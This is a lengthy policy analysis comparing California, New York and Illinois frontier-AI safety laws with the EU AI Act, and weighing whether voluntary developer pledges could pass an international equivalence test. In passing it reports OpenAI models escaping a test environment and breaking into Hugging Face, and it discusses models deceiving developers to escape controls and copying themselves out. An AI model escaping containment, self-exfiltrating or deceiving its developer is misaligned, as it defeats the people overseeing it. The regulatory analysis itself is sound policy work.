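New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stronger than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition of an amendment. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the amendment an example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other governments adopt California's rules. Legislators dropped the ban on risky releases and the whistleblower protections. They also dropped an audit requirement, after what the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes as months of negotiations with heavy industry influence.

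The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds and nearly the same framework duty, but is stricter in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, supervises the law. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and contacts, which they must renew every two years. This requirement is a little like licensing, but the statement contains nothing about the model's safety.

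Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

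Illinois requires an audit of a developer's compliance with its own framework, not an evaluation of the model. A developer with a lax framework could follow it faithfully and receive a clean report while selling a dangerous product. Still, the audits would provide evidence that nobody has for the White House and Seoul pledges, because an outsider would check whether staff followed the published framework.

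Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's centre on regulation, sees the three laws as apparently coordinated, with California requiring transparency, New York creating an oversight office and Illinois requiring audits. The table compares them with the EU regime and mostly follows CSIS. Its US reporting deadlines come from the statutes instead, because CSIS gives 15 days for Illinois but the enrolled text sets 72 hours. The start dates for New York and Illinois come from law firm publications, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to governments.

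| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add smaller models | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue needed for full duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Risks | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Weapons, cyberattack or serious crime, loss of control | Same as California | Same as California |
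| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Outside checks | Evaluators, with exceptions | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any | Annual audit |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, under a separate EU law | Yes, for safety staff | None in the act | Yes |
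| Power to stop an unsafe release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

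In December 2026, only the California law is in operation. The EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the three state laws, according to CSIS, although New York and Illinois allow less time to report most incidents.

### Who is covered, and what a breach costs

The difference in thresholds matters most for medium-sized companies. A developer with revenue of $300 million might have used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train its best model. That is three times the EU threshold, so the developer would have all four Article 55 duties unless it could persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. It would have no duties in California, because the model is at less than a third of the state's threshold.

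If the same developer trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 FLOP while its revenue stays at $300 million, it becomes a frontier developer under California's law. It then has to publish short release reports and report incidents, but it does not need a safety framework and is not subject to the $1 million penalty.

CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, about fifteen models fell between the two thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and three were above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). By those estimates, California's threshold leaves out about five in six of the models that the EU presumes to be risky. The true proportion is probably lower, as developers seldom publish their training compute. None of Anthropic's models is among the three, but in December 2025 the company published a framework written for SB 53, so it evidently considers itself covered.

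California's legislators chose the high threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This makes sense if the greatest dangers appear first in the largest models. But Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047 that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and SB 53 covers them no better than SB 1047 would have. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report on such developers, though binding them would still have required a new law. The final act only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

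The EU and California differ much more in their penalties than in their thresholds. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion (3 per cent of turnover), while California's is $1 million per violation.

Suppose that skipping a required safety step lets this developer release a model early and earn an extra $100 million. If it cares only about money and keeps the gain, the breach stops paying when the probability of a penalty, p, multiplied by the fine, F, equals the gain, G. The break-even probability is therefore p = G ÷ F:

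- In the EU, $100 million ÷ $1.5 billion is about 6.7 per cent, so a one-in-fifteen chance of the maximum fine is enough to deter the breach.
- In California, $100 million ÷ $1 million is 100, and no probability can be higher than 1. Even if the state always caught the developer, it would come out $99 million ahead.

California could deter this breach only by proving at least 100 separate violations. New York or Illinois would need to prove 34 under their penalty scales, since one penalty of $1 million and 33 of $3 million add up to $100 million. The California statute does not specify how to count violations. One skipped test might count as three: departing from the framework, publishing a defective release report and making a false statement about compliance.

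The EU figure assumes the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose. With a fine of $150 million, a tenth of the maximum, the break-even probability would be 67 per cent. Any fine below 0.2 per cent of turnover would leave the developer in profit even if the Commission always caught the breach. Still, the Commission's existing powers allow it to make such a breach unprofitable, whereas California's do not.

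A fairer calculation would include the damage to the developer's reputation. If a lawsuit by the attorney general cost the developer $400 million in lost business on top of the penalty, the break-even probability in California would fall to about 25 per cent. A loss that large is plausible for a company that sells to banks and hospitals. But a newspaper story about a broken pledge could do the same damage, so the statute's only added effect is to make a breach easier to prove. An examiner applying FATF's standard for sanctions would probably find California's penalties too low for the companies that matter most.

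### The first year of SB 53

The first public allegation of an SB 53 violation came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

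The dispute shows a weakness in holding companies to their own documents. To win, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to read a company's unclear sentence more strictly than the company does. A developer that lost could then rewrite the sentence within 30 days. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, just as they have a reason to write vague promises under deception law.

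California has not announced any penalty under SB 53. Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027.

The hardest test came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That is a natural reading of the definitions, since nobody died or suffered bodily injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. The nearest category requires both that a model deceive its developer to escape its controls and that catastrophic risk materially increase, and the state evidently was not convinced that the break-in met both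 conditions.

The EU's rules treat a similar event differently, since the Commission holds that OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident in May to it. OpenAI never filed that report, so in practice the EU did little better. But the Commission, unlike California, now has a breach it can investigate. In an equivalence test, this would be good evidence that the two reporting duties are not equivalent, even though policy comparisons describe them in similar words.

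OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also links the request to the hack. A stricter statute would bind OpenAI's competitors too, so the request fits the argument Anthropic made when it dropped its promise to pause.

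Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. In early September Newsom signed two further laws, which set up a system for certifying independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. The executive order of 18 September set deadlines in 2027 for putting both into operation. It also asked state officials to advise on four changes to the AI safety laws:

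- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large developers;
- having outsiders verify the frameworks, release reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control of the kind seen in 2026.

Newsom's AI safety order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

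The officials answered on 18 November. They recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing through training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also proposed powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. LAist covered the shutdown power in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

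If the legislature adopted all of these recommendations, California would have the three things SB 53 lacks and would in some respects be stricter than the EU. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill. An examiner in December 2026 could count only the law in force.

### Whether a state's law can count for the whole country

To judge SB 53's strength apart from its status as a state law, suppose Congress enacted it word for word. The United States would then have what EMIR calls "legally binding requirements", at least for the large developers, and what FATF calls "law". These would have far more legal force than any pledge. The United States would probably still fail on supervision and sanctions, because the act lets no authority demand test data or examine a model, and its cap on penalties is low. On content, a club that asked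 only whether the law adequately fulfilled its objectives might accept it if the definition of an incident were changed. Under an "essentially equivalent" standard, the freedom to rewrite thresholds would be a more serious problem.

SB 53 is a California law, but it reaches well beyond the state. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California, and SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no territorial limit. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but that includes almost any model sold nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have created a de facto national compliance standard. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a critic of such laws, predicted much the same about California in the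 libertarian magazine Reason.

The courts may accept this reach. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although farms in other states raised nearly all of the pork sold there. A developer based outside New York could avoid that state's law by refusing customers there and training its models elsewhere, but few would give up such a large market. The more realistic gap is a company outside the three states that uses a powerful model only internally. New York and probably Illinois could not regulate it, and it is unclear whether California could.

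The European Commission has credited state law to the United States before. American states write and enforce most of the rules for insurance companies, and in 2015 the Commission provisionally accepted those rules as equivalent to the EU's for some purposes. However, every state regulates insurers, and the state regulators coordinate through a national association, whereas only three states have frontier AI laws. The precedent therefore supports crediting state law in general more than it supports crediting SB 53.

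A club would also want to exchange information with the supervisor, as ESMA does with foreign authorities. California's law allows incident reports to be passed to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not list foreign regulators. Illinois has nearly the same list. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities at their discretion", which might include the EU's AI Office. States cannot make treaties, and they need the consent of Congress for binding agreements with foreign governments. A club could work with states informally, but only the federal government could commit the country.

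The greatest difficulty is pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that SB 53 became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and in 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws before dropping it. A June 2026 draft bill would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but replace them with similar federal duties.

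CSIS sees the state laws as a template for a federal one and argues that they are consistent with the administration's own goals. If Congress replaced them with a similar federal law, there would no longer be a problem of crediting a state's law to the whole country. If Congress pre-empted them without a replacement, a certificate that rested on SB 53 would immediately lose its basis. Until Congress acts, an American official who cited SB 53 to a foreign examiner would be relying on the kind of law that the federal government has a task force to challenge.

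The federal government can also weaken SB 53 without passing a law. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, and the leading American developers sell to the federal government. If a Pentagon contract for a model barred the developer from disclosing certain test results, California's reporting duties would not apply to those results. A foreign examiner might never learn of this, because the contract terms could be secret.

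## Arguments for and against counting pledges as a comparable regime

California, New York and Illinois have put part of the pledges into law, but an American official defending the whole country's regime to a foreign examiner would still have to rely mostly on company promises. Nobody has had to do this yet, because no club or equivalence test exists. Each of the two arguments below combines claims from different people, most of whom were not considering equivalence tests.

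### The argument against

1. A club gives access in return for a lasting reduction in risk.
2. The reduction lasts only if developers cannot drop their safeguards when competitors press them.
3. Developers can drop a pledge.
4. So pledges do not give a club what it wants in return for access.

Belfield and Trager et al. both treat access as a reward for regulating. A defender of pledges could argue that the reduction in risk doesn't have to be permanent, because a club could admit a country while its developers behave well and expel it when they stop. But anyone who steals a model's weights before the club reacts will keep them, and expulsion also hurts the other members. The safeguards therefore have to last at least as long as the club takes to notice a lapse and act on it, which could be years.

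The companies themselves say competition weakens voluntary safeguards. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested no company could slow development without help from regulators. Wildeford and the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) both describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two developers each choose whether to keep a costly safeguard. If both keep it, each earns 3. If only one drops it, that developer earns 4 and its rival earns 1. If both drop it, each earns 2. Whatever the rival does, a developer earns 1 more by dropping the safeguard, so both drop it and earn 2 instead of 3. If a developer also loses F by dropping the safeguard, keeping it becomes the better choice once F is greater than 1.

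F could be a fine, but it could also be lost customers or a lawsuit. Wildeford argues that reputation and liability already put pressure on companies that make public commitments. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the example of Volvo, which became known for safety. It made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars.

The comparison with seat belts is too favourable to AI pledges, because seat belts protect the person who buys the car. Most people who pay for a chatbot gain nothing they would notice from the safeguards that stop a stranger from using it to make a pathogen. The record also suggests that F has often been too small. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and, as Wildeford notes, dropped the promise in 2025. OpenAI promised its safety team a fifth of the computing power it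 had secured, but according to Arbel the team got only 1 or 2 per cent. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well", but in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause.

Developers sometimes hold back without a law requiring it. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026. CSIS considers that decision consistent with the Seoul pledge, but points out that no authority could have compelled it and that another company might have decided differently. OpenAI paused its own training only after the break-in at Hugging Face. Sam Altman, who runs the company, said the break-in had forced the pause, according to Axios.

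Developers can drop their pledges. Even Anthropic's old promise to pause had an escape clause. According to GovAI, a footnote in the policy's second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Ayobami (2025) warned about this clause in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* ten months before Anthropic dropped the promise, arguing that competing laboratories should never have the discretion to abandon vital safeguards.

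A regime made up of separate pledges can also fail if any one developer breaks its pledge. Suppose that each of five developers has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its pledge in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five keep their pledges for three years is 0.9^15, or about 21 per cent. Real developers watch each other, which makes it more likely both that they all keep their pledges and that they all break them. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

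Defenders of pledges can reply that statutes aren't permanent either. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems before they applied, though it left the frontier rules in force. New York's legislators removed the strongest parts of their law, and Congress could override all three state laws.

But a change in the law applies to every developer, so it gives none of them an advantage over its competitors. Legislators also usually need months of public debate, which gives an examiner some warning. Companies can revise their pledges much faster. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July, so an examiner would have had to read a new one about once a month.

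Unenforced laws are a more serious problem for the argument against pledges. If nobody checks whether developers obey a statute, F is small again and they are about as free as if they had only made a pledge. The law still has some value, because a government could start enforcing it without the developers' consent, but an unused power to enforce it does not provide the lower risk the club wanted.

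CSIS concludes that only a binding regime can guarantee restraint "as a matter of right rather than goodwill". This is correct if a comparable regime must guarantee restraint. A regime made only of pledges cannot guarantee lasting protection, but neither can an unenforced statute, for the same reason.

### The argument for

1. An equivalence test compares results.
2. Leading developers already do much of what the EU's Code of Practice asks.
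3. So a country whose leading developers make and keep pledges gets comparable results.

The precedents partly support comparing results. The European Commission looks for the same "substantive outcome" in foreign rules on clearing houses, and the WTO accepted a standard of comparable effectiveness in its shrimp ruling. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting of experts who advised Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, and to keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency.

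However, those experts wanted assurances from public authorities, and all the precedents require binding rules as well as good results. A club that accepted pledges because of their results would be applying a more lenient test than any that exists. This might be justified, since the existing tests come from fields where most countries already had statutes.

There is good evidence that the developers' policies resemble the Code. Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the Code's safety measures. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that the framework the Code requires resembles companies' existing policies.

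CSIS attributes this to "coevolution", in which many of the same people and companies helped shape the rules on both sides of the Atlantic. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, publicly supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another group and helped write the report that guided California's later legislation.

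The Code still goes further than the pledges. According to a comparison by METR (2026), it recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release and calls for new outside evaluations of a developer's most capable models at least every six months. Signatories must also protect their models against theft by insiders, and under the Code, insider threats include a model that copies itself out. The White House and Seoul pledges contain nothing as specific.

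Similar policies would not produce comparable results if important developers had no policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares developers' policies with the Code's measures. It lists documents for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. An American official could fairly reply that the United States is not responsible for Chinese companies, and that all the leading American developers have signed at least one pledge.

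That answer holds only if no newcomer reaches the frontier. In July 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese company that was not among the 20 Seoul signatories METR listed in December 2025, released its Kimi K3 model. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that developers ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard. An American company that rose as quickly would have no obligations to the federal government under either pledge.

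It is also hard to tell whether companies do what their policies describe, partly because many of the commitments are vague, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found. Defenders of pledges can point out that Europe has the same problem, since the AI Office and its outside evaluators have struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web. But if nobody can observe the results in either place, an examiner has no grounds for calling the results comparable, and the EU at least has the power to demand the missing evidence.

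### Conduct that foreign law caused

Even if an examiner could show that American developers behave as well as the Code requires, EU law might be the reason. Nearly all of them sell in Europe, so they have to comply with the AI Act whatever they promised at home. Suppose that an examiner tracks ten safety measures at an American developer, with these invented results:

| Rules that apply to the developer | Measures it follows |
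|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| American pledge only | 5 |
| EU law only | 8 |
| Both | 8 |

The examiner can observe only the last row, because the developer is subject to both. The pledge would achieve only five out of ten by itself, although the observed eight looks equivalent.

The difference matters most if recognition replaces the EU's own rules, for example by letting American developers follow their home regime instead of Article 55. The developer in the table would then need to follow only its pledge, and would drop from eight measures to five. The EU would have recognised the American regime because of results that depended on EU law, and recognition would remove that law's effect. This problem would not arise if the EU kept its duties in force and the club only lowered trade barriers. But other club members might still suffer if the developer later left the European market, because they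 would have been relying on EU law without knowing it.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that EU law does affect American developers:

- The European Commission says that its AI Office has held technical dialogues with developers since August 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risk.
- OpenAI explained how its safety work matches the Code just before enforcement began, according to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.
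- Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, as GovAI notes, so it could loosen its voluntary policy while leaving its legal commitments alone.

Other evidence favours the home regime. Anthropic published its first policy two years before the EU's duties took effect, and GovAI considers company frameworks a foundation for the EU's rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also subject to EU law if they offer their most capable models in Europe, yet neither has published a framework, so something besides EU law must explain why the American companies have. This comparison is weak because the Commission could not punish anyone until August 2026 and the Code seldom requires developers to publish their frameworks.

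An examiner could try to separate the causes by looking at models that a developer uses only internally or sells only outside Europe. If the developer tested those models just as carefully, the home regime or the company's own interests would deserve more of the credit. But developers disclose little about internal models, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers them. Conduct before August 2025 would not settle the matter either, because the Act had been law for a year by then and companies were preparing for it. An official seeking credit for the American regime would probably have to ask developers for internal records showing why they adopted each measure.

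### Three imagined countries

Each of these imagined countries has five frontier developers and wants to join the club. In this example, a careful developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a severe accident each year, and a careless one has a 1 per cent chance. The total risk is then about 0.5 per cent a year with five careful developers and about 5 per cent with five careless ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

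A country that copies the EU's duties and fines into its own law but employs nobody to check compliance would pass a form-based test, because the right statute exists. An outcome-based examiner would know only that the risk is between 0.5 and 5 per cent. Under *Schrems*, which requires protection to work in practice, this uncertainty would count against the country.

The EU is in a somewhat similar position to this country. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, 38 of whom work on AI safety, and that the Commission has proposed 38 more for enforcement.

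In one hypothetical case, all five developers keep their pledges, and a public institute tests every model and publishes what it finds. The risk is about 0.5 per cent, and the country can prove this better than any real government could today. The country passes an outcome-based test but fails a form-based one, because no developer has to give the institute access.

This is the hardest of the three cases for opponents of pledges, because a form-based test would reject the safest country. The closest real example may be the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Arbel cites it as proof that a safety culture can come before regulation. But every American nuclear plant already needed a federal licence, so an operator that ignored the institute still answered to a regulator.

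Arbel also mentions a voluntary federal workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industry averages. It, too, operates on top of binding safety law, and it admits workplaces that already have good records.

An examiner could also ask why the country hasn't passed a law. If all five developers already do what a statute would require, the law would cost them very little. The government might have a good answer, such as a deadlocked legislature. But if the developers opposed the law, the examiner would have reason to doubt that they planned to keep their pledges.

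In another country, four developers keep their pledges and a fifth refuses to sign any. The country fails a form-based test, and its result on an outcome-based test depends on what the examiner measures. Counting companies gives 80 per cent compliance. Adding up the risks, 0.1 per cent from each careful developer and 1 per cent from the holdout, gives 4 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.4 per cent, nearly three times the risk in the country where everyone keeps their pledges. The holdout causes about 70 per cent of that risk.

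If the holdout were far behind the frontier, its risk might be only 0.2 per cent and the country's total 0.6 per cent, which a club could reasonably accept. But a holdout near the frontier also puts pressure on the other four, because it can release models sooner and spend less on safety. If all four gave way, the country's total risk would rise to 5 per cent.

| Country | Form-based test | Outcome-based test |
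|---|---|---|
| Strict law, no inspectors | Pass | Fail, for lack of evidence |
| All pledges kept, checked by an institute | Fail | Pass, while every developer keeps cooperating |
| All but one developer keep their pledges | Fail | Fail, unless the holdout is far behind the frontier |

A test like EMIR's, which demands binding rules, effective supervision and an equivalent outcome, would reject all three countries.

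### Whether it is fair to demand binding rules

Governments that rely on pledges could object that a club that demands statutes imposes one legal tradition on everyone else. Japanese ministries, for example, have long steered companies through informal guidance, which is usually followed. American politicians make a cruder objection. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under its digital competition rules, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares. *From Turing to Tomorrow* considers the possibility that the Trump administration would treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach.

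Trade law offers a partial answer. Since the shrimp ruling, an importing country may require a programme comparable in effectiveness to its own, including credible enforcement, but may not require an identical one. A club could likewise require that some authority can enforce the rules, but let each country choose between a statute, ministerial order, licence condition or enforceable guideline. FATF already accepts most of these for most purposes.

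Europe is also not alone in using binding rules. Japan licenses nuclear plants, and the United States certifies aircraft and approves drugs before they go on sale. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei uses cars, aeroplanes and drugs as models for AI regulation. A government that regulates those industries by law cannot easily claim that binding rules for AI developers would be foreign to its traditions.

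The fairness objection is stronger when it concerns who wrote the standard. CSIS notes that people from the Global South were conspicuously absent from the process that produced today's frontier AI rules. A club that judged Kenya or Chile by those rules would hold them to a standard they had little say in. In the shrimp case, the United States' effort to negotiate an agreement with other countries counted in its favour. A club could answer the objection better if applicants could help write its standard.

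### Flexible rules for a fast-moving field

Even some supporters of regulation think binding rules could come too early. The Berlin think tank interface warns that overly specific rules can become obsolete before anyone implements them. Wildeford cites the American law on environmental reviews, which has delayed clean energy projects for years and so harmed the environment it was meant to protect. Aviation regulation developed more slowly. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily, and the government later based its regulations on them.

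Arbel adds that nobody knows yet which rules to write. Scores on many AI safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, so a law that required a certain score might reward capability rather than safety.

Strict thresholds can also backfire. Anthropic's old policy required expensive protections, or even a pause, if a model reached a higher danger level. According to GovAI, this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached that level. A law that let developers grade their own models would create the same incentive, and large fines would make it stronger.

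These are good reasons to avoid detailed rules, but a rule can be general and still be binding. The AI Act's four duties for frontier models take up a few lines, and the details are in a Code that regulators can revise. Ayobami describes a similar arrangement in banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed their own scenarios for testing whether they could survive a recession. Since the 2010 reform, the Federal Reserve has set the scenarios, and banks can use their own models to estimate the effects. An AI regulator could likewise specify the dangers that every developer must test for and let developers choose the methods.

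The aviation example is less reassuring for frontier AI because airlines had decades to develop their standards and could learn from each crash. Wildeford thinks AI may move too quickly for this, and that some accidents could be too large to learn from. Countries with pledges can fairly ask a club not to demand detailed technical rules, but that does not justify asking it to accept rules that developers can abandon whenever they like.

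### Whether the EU regime is strong enough to be the benchmark

Others think the EU's own rules are too weak for a club to use as its standard. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that the developers partly set. Each company decides what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

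In a November open letter to EU leaders, several civil society groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

On the other side, Lawfare ranks the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) defends the Code as a model that other governments can learn from. Both sides can be right, because the AI Office has strong legal powers but has barely used them, and the Act leaves the most important safety decisions to developers.

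If the critics are right, a club has to decide whether it wants a relative or an absolute standard. Under a relative standard, the United States would only have to match the EU. An examiner could not reject the United States for letting developers set their own risk thresholds, since European law does the same. The main remaining differences would be that the United States does not require developers to report incidents and has no authority that can demand information from every frontier developer, investigate it and punish it. An absolute standard would be harder to meet. The argument against pledges starts from the premise that a regime must achieve a lasting reduction in risk, and the EU cannot yet show that its law has done so.

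Amodei has asked for more than either regime provides. In June 2026, according to Axios, he wrote that existing transparency legislation was not enough and called for "more serious and binding regulation". In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which would benefit if a club accepted American pledges, so his doubts about self-regulation deserve some weight. But an established developer can also gain from strict rules that newer competitors would struggle to meet.

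## Partial, conditional and temporary recognition

An equivalence test can lead to partial, conditional or temporary recognition. The EU has recognised British rules for a few years at a time, and it has accepted manufacturers' voluntary commitments in place of regulation if they met listed conditions. It also recognises American protections for European data only at companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. An AI club could adapt any of these arrangements for a country that relies on voluntary commitments.

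### Recognition with an expiry date

The European Commission has made three time-limited decisions on British clearing houses since 2020. The first ran for 18 months from January 2021, the second until June 2025, and the current one ends on 30 June 2028. The Commission's 2021 decisions on British data protection were the first adequacy decisions with an expiry date, originally 27 June 2025. Britain was passing a new data law that summer, so the Commission extended the decisions by six months to assess the final text. It then renewed them until 27 December 2031.

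Expiry dates serve different purposes. Britain's data law matched the EU's when Britain left, but the worry was that it would change later. The expiry date means recognition ends unless the Commission reviews it and decides to renew it. Without that date, anyone who wanted to end recognition would have to gather evidence and persuade the Commission to offend a neighbour.

For clearing houses, the problem was that the EU depended on London. The deadlines were meant to give European banks time to move some business out of the city, but few moved enough, so the Commission kept extending them. The EU eventually passed a law that requires many firms trading these contracts to keep an active account at a clearing house inside the Union. A deadline puts little pressure on a foreign country if everyone knows that the examiner will have to extend it.

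The length of recognition also matters. If a regime weakens at a random point during the recognition term, recognition continues for half the term on average, unless somebody notices sooner. For a six-year decision like the current one on data, that is three years, longer than the roughly 29 months that Anthropic's promise to pause lasted. For frontier AI, a one-year term would be more sensible, with automatic suspension if a leading developer weakened its safety framework.

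Both British cases began with a country that already had binding law. The closest precedent for recognizing law that does not exist yet is the provisional status the EU gave American insurance rules. EU insurance law allows this status for ten years at a time if the country has, or may adopt, a regime that could be judged equivalent. But the country must already have solvency rules and an independent supervisor. A similar rule for AI would help a government with a narrow statute and a working regulator, and would do little for one with only pledges.

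### Industry promises under ecodesign law

EU ecodesign law sets energy and environmental standards for products. Under a 2009 directive, the Commission could refrain from regulating a product if its manufacturers offered an agreement that would achieve the same goals faster or more cheaply. Unlike the car makers' agreement of 1998, these agreements had to meet nine criteria in the directive. In 2016 the Commission added guidelines with numerical thresholds, such as a requirement that signatories account for at least 80 per cent of the units sold.

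The Commission accepted three agreements, on complex set-top boxes, on printers and copiers, and on games consoles. The console agreement was the easiest to run, since Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony make nearly all consoles. It caps the power a console may use while showing menus or playing video, but not while playing games, which is what most people buy a console to do. An independent inspector checks compliance.

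The printer agreement fared worse. In March 2020 the Commission gave the industry six months to produce a more ambitious agreement that also covered cartridges, and warned that it would otherwise regulate. The industry's proposals did not satisfy the Commission, which announced in 2022 that it would prepare binding rules.

A 2024 regulation has replaced the directive but still allows such agreements. The 80 per cent minimum is now in the law itself, and the Commission can regulate if an agreement it has accepted stops meeting the criteria.

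The Seoul pledge would do badly against the nine criteria of 2009:

| Criterion | What it asks | Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Any company in the sector can join | Met: four companies joined after the summit |
| Added value | More than companies would do anyway | Doubtful: several already tested their models |
| Representativeness | A large majority of the sector | Met among leading American developers, but not worldwide |
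| Quantified and staged objectives | Measurable targets, with interim steps | Not met: one deadline, for publishing a framework |
| Involvement of civil society | Published reports that outsiders can comment on | Partly met: most frameworks are public |
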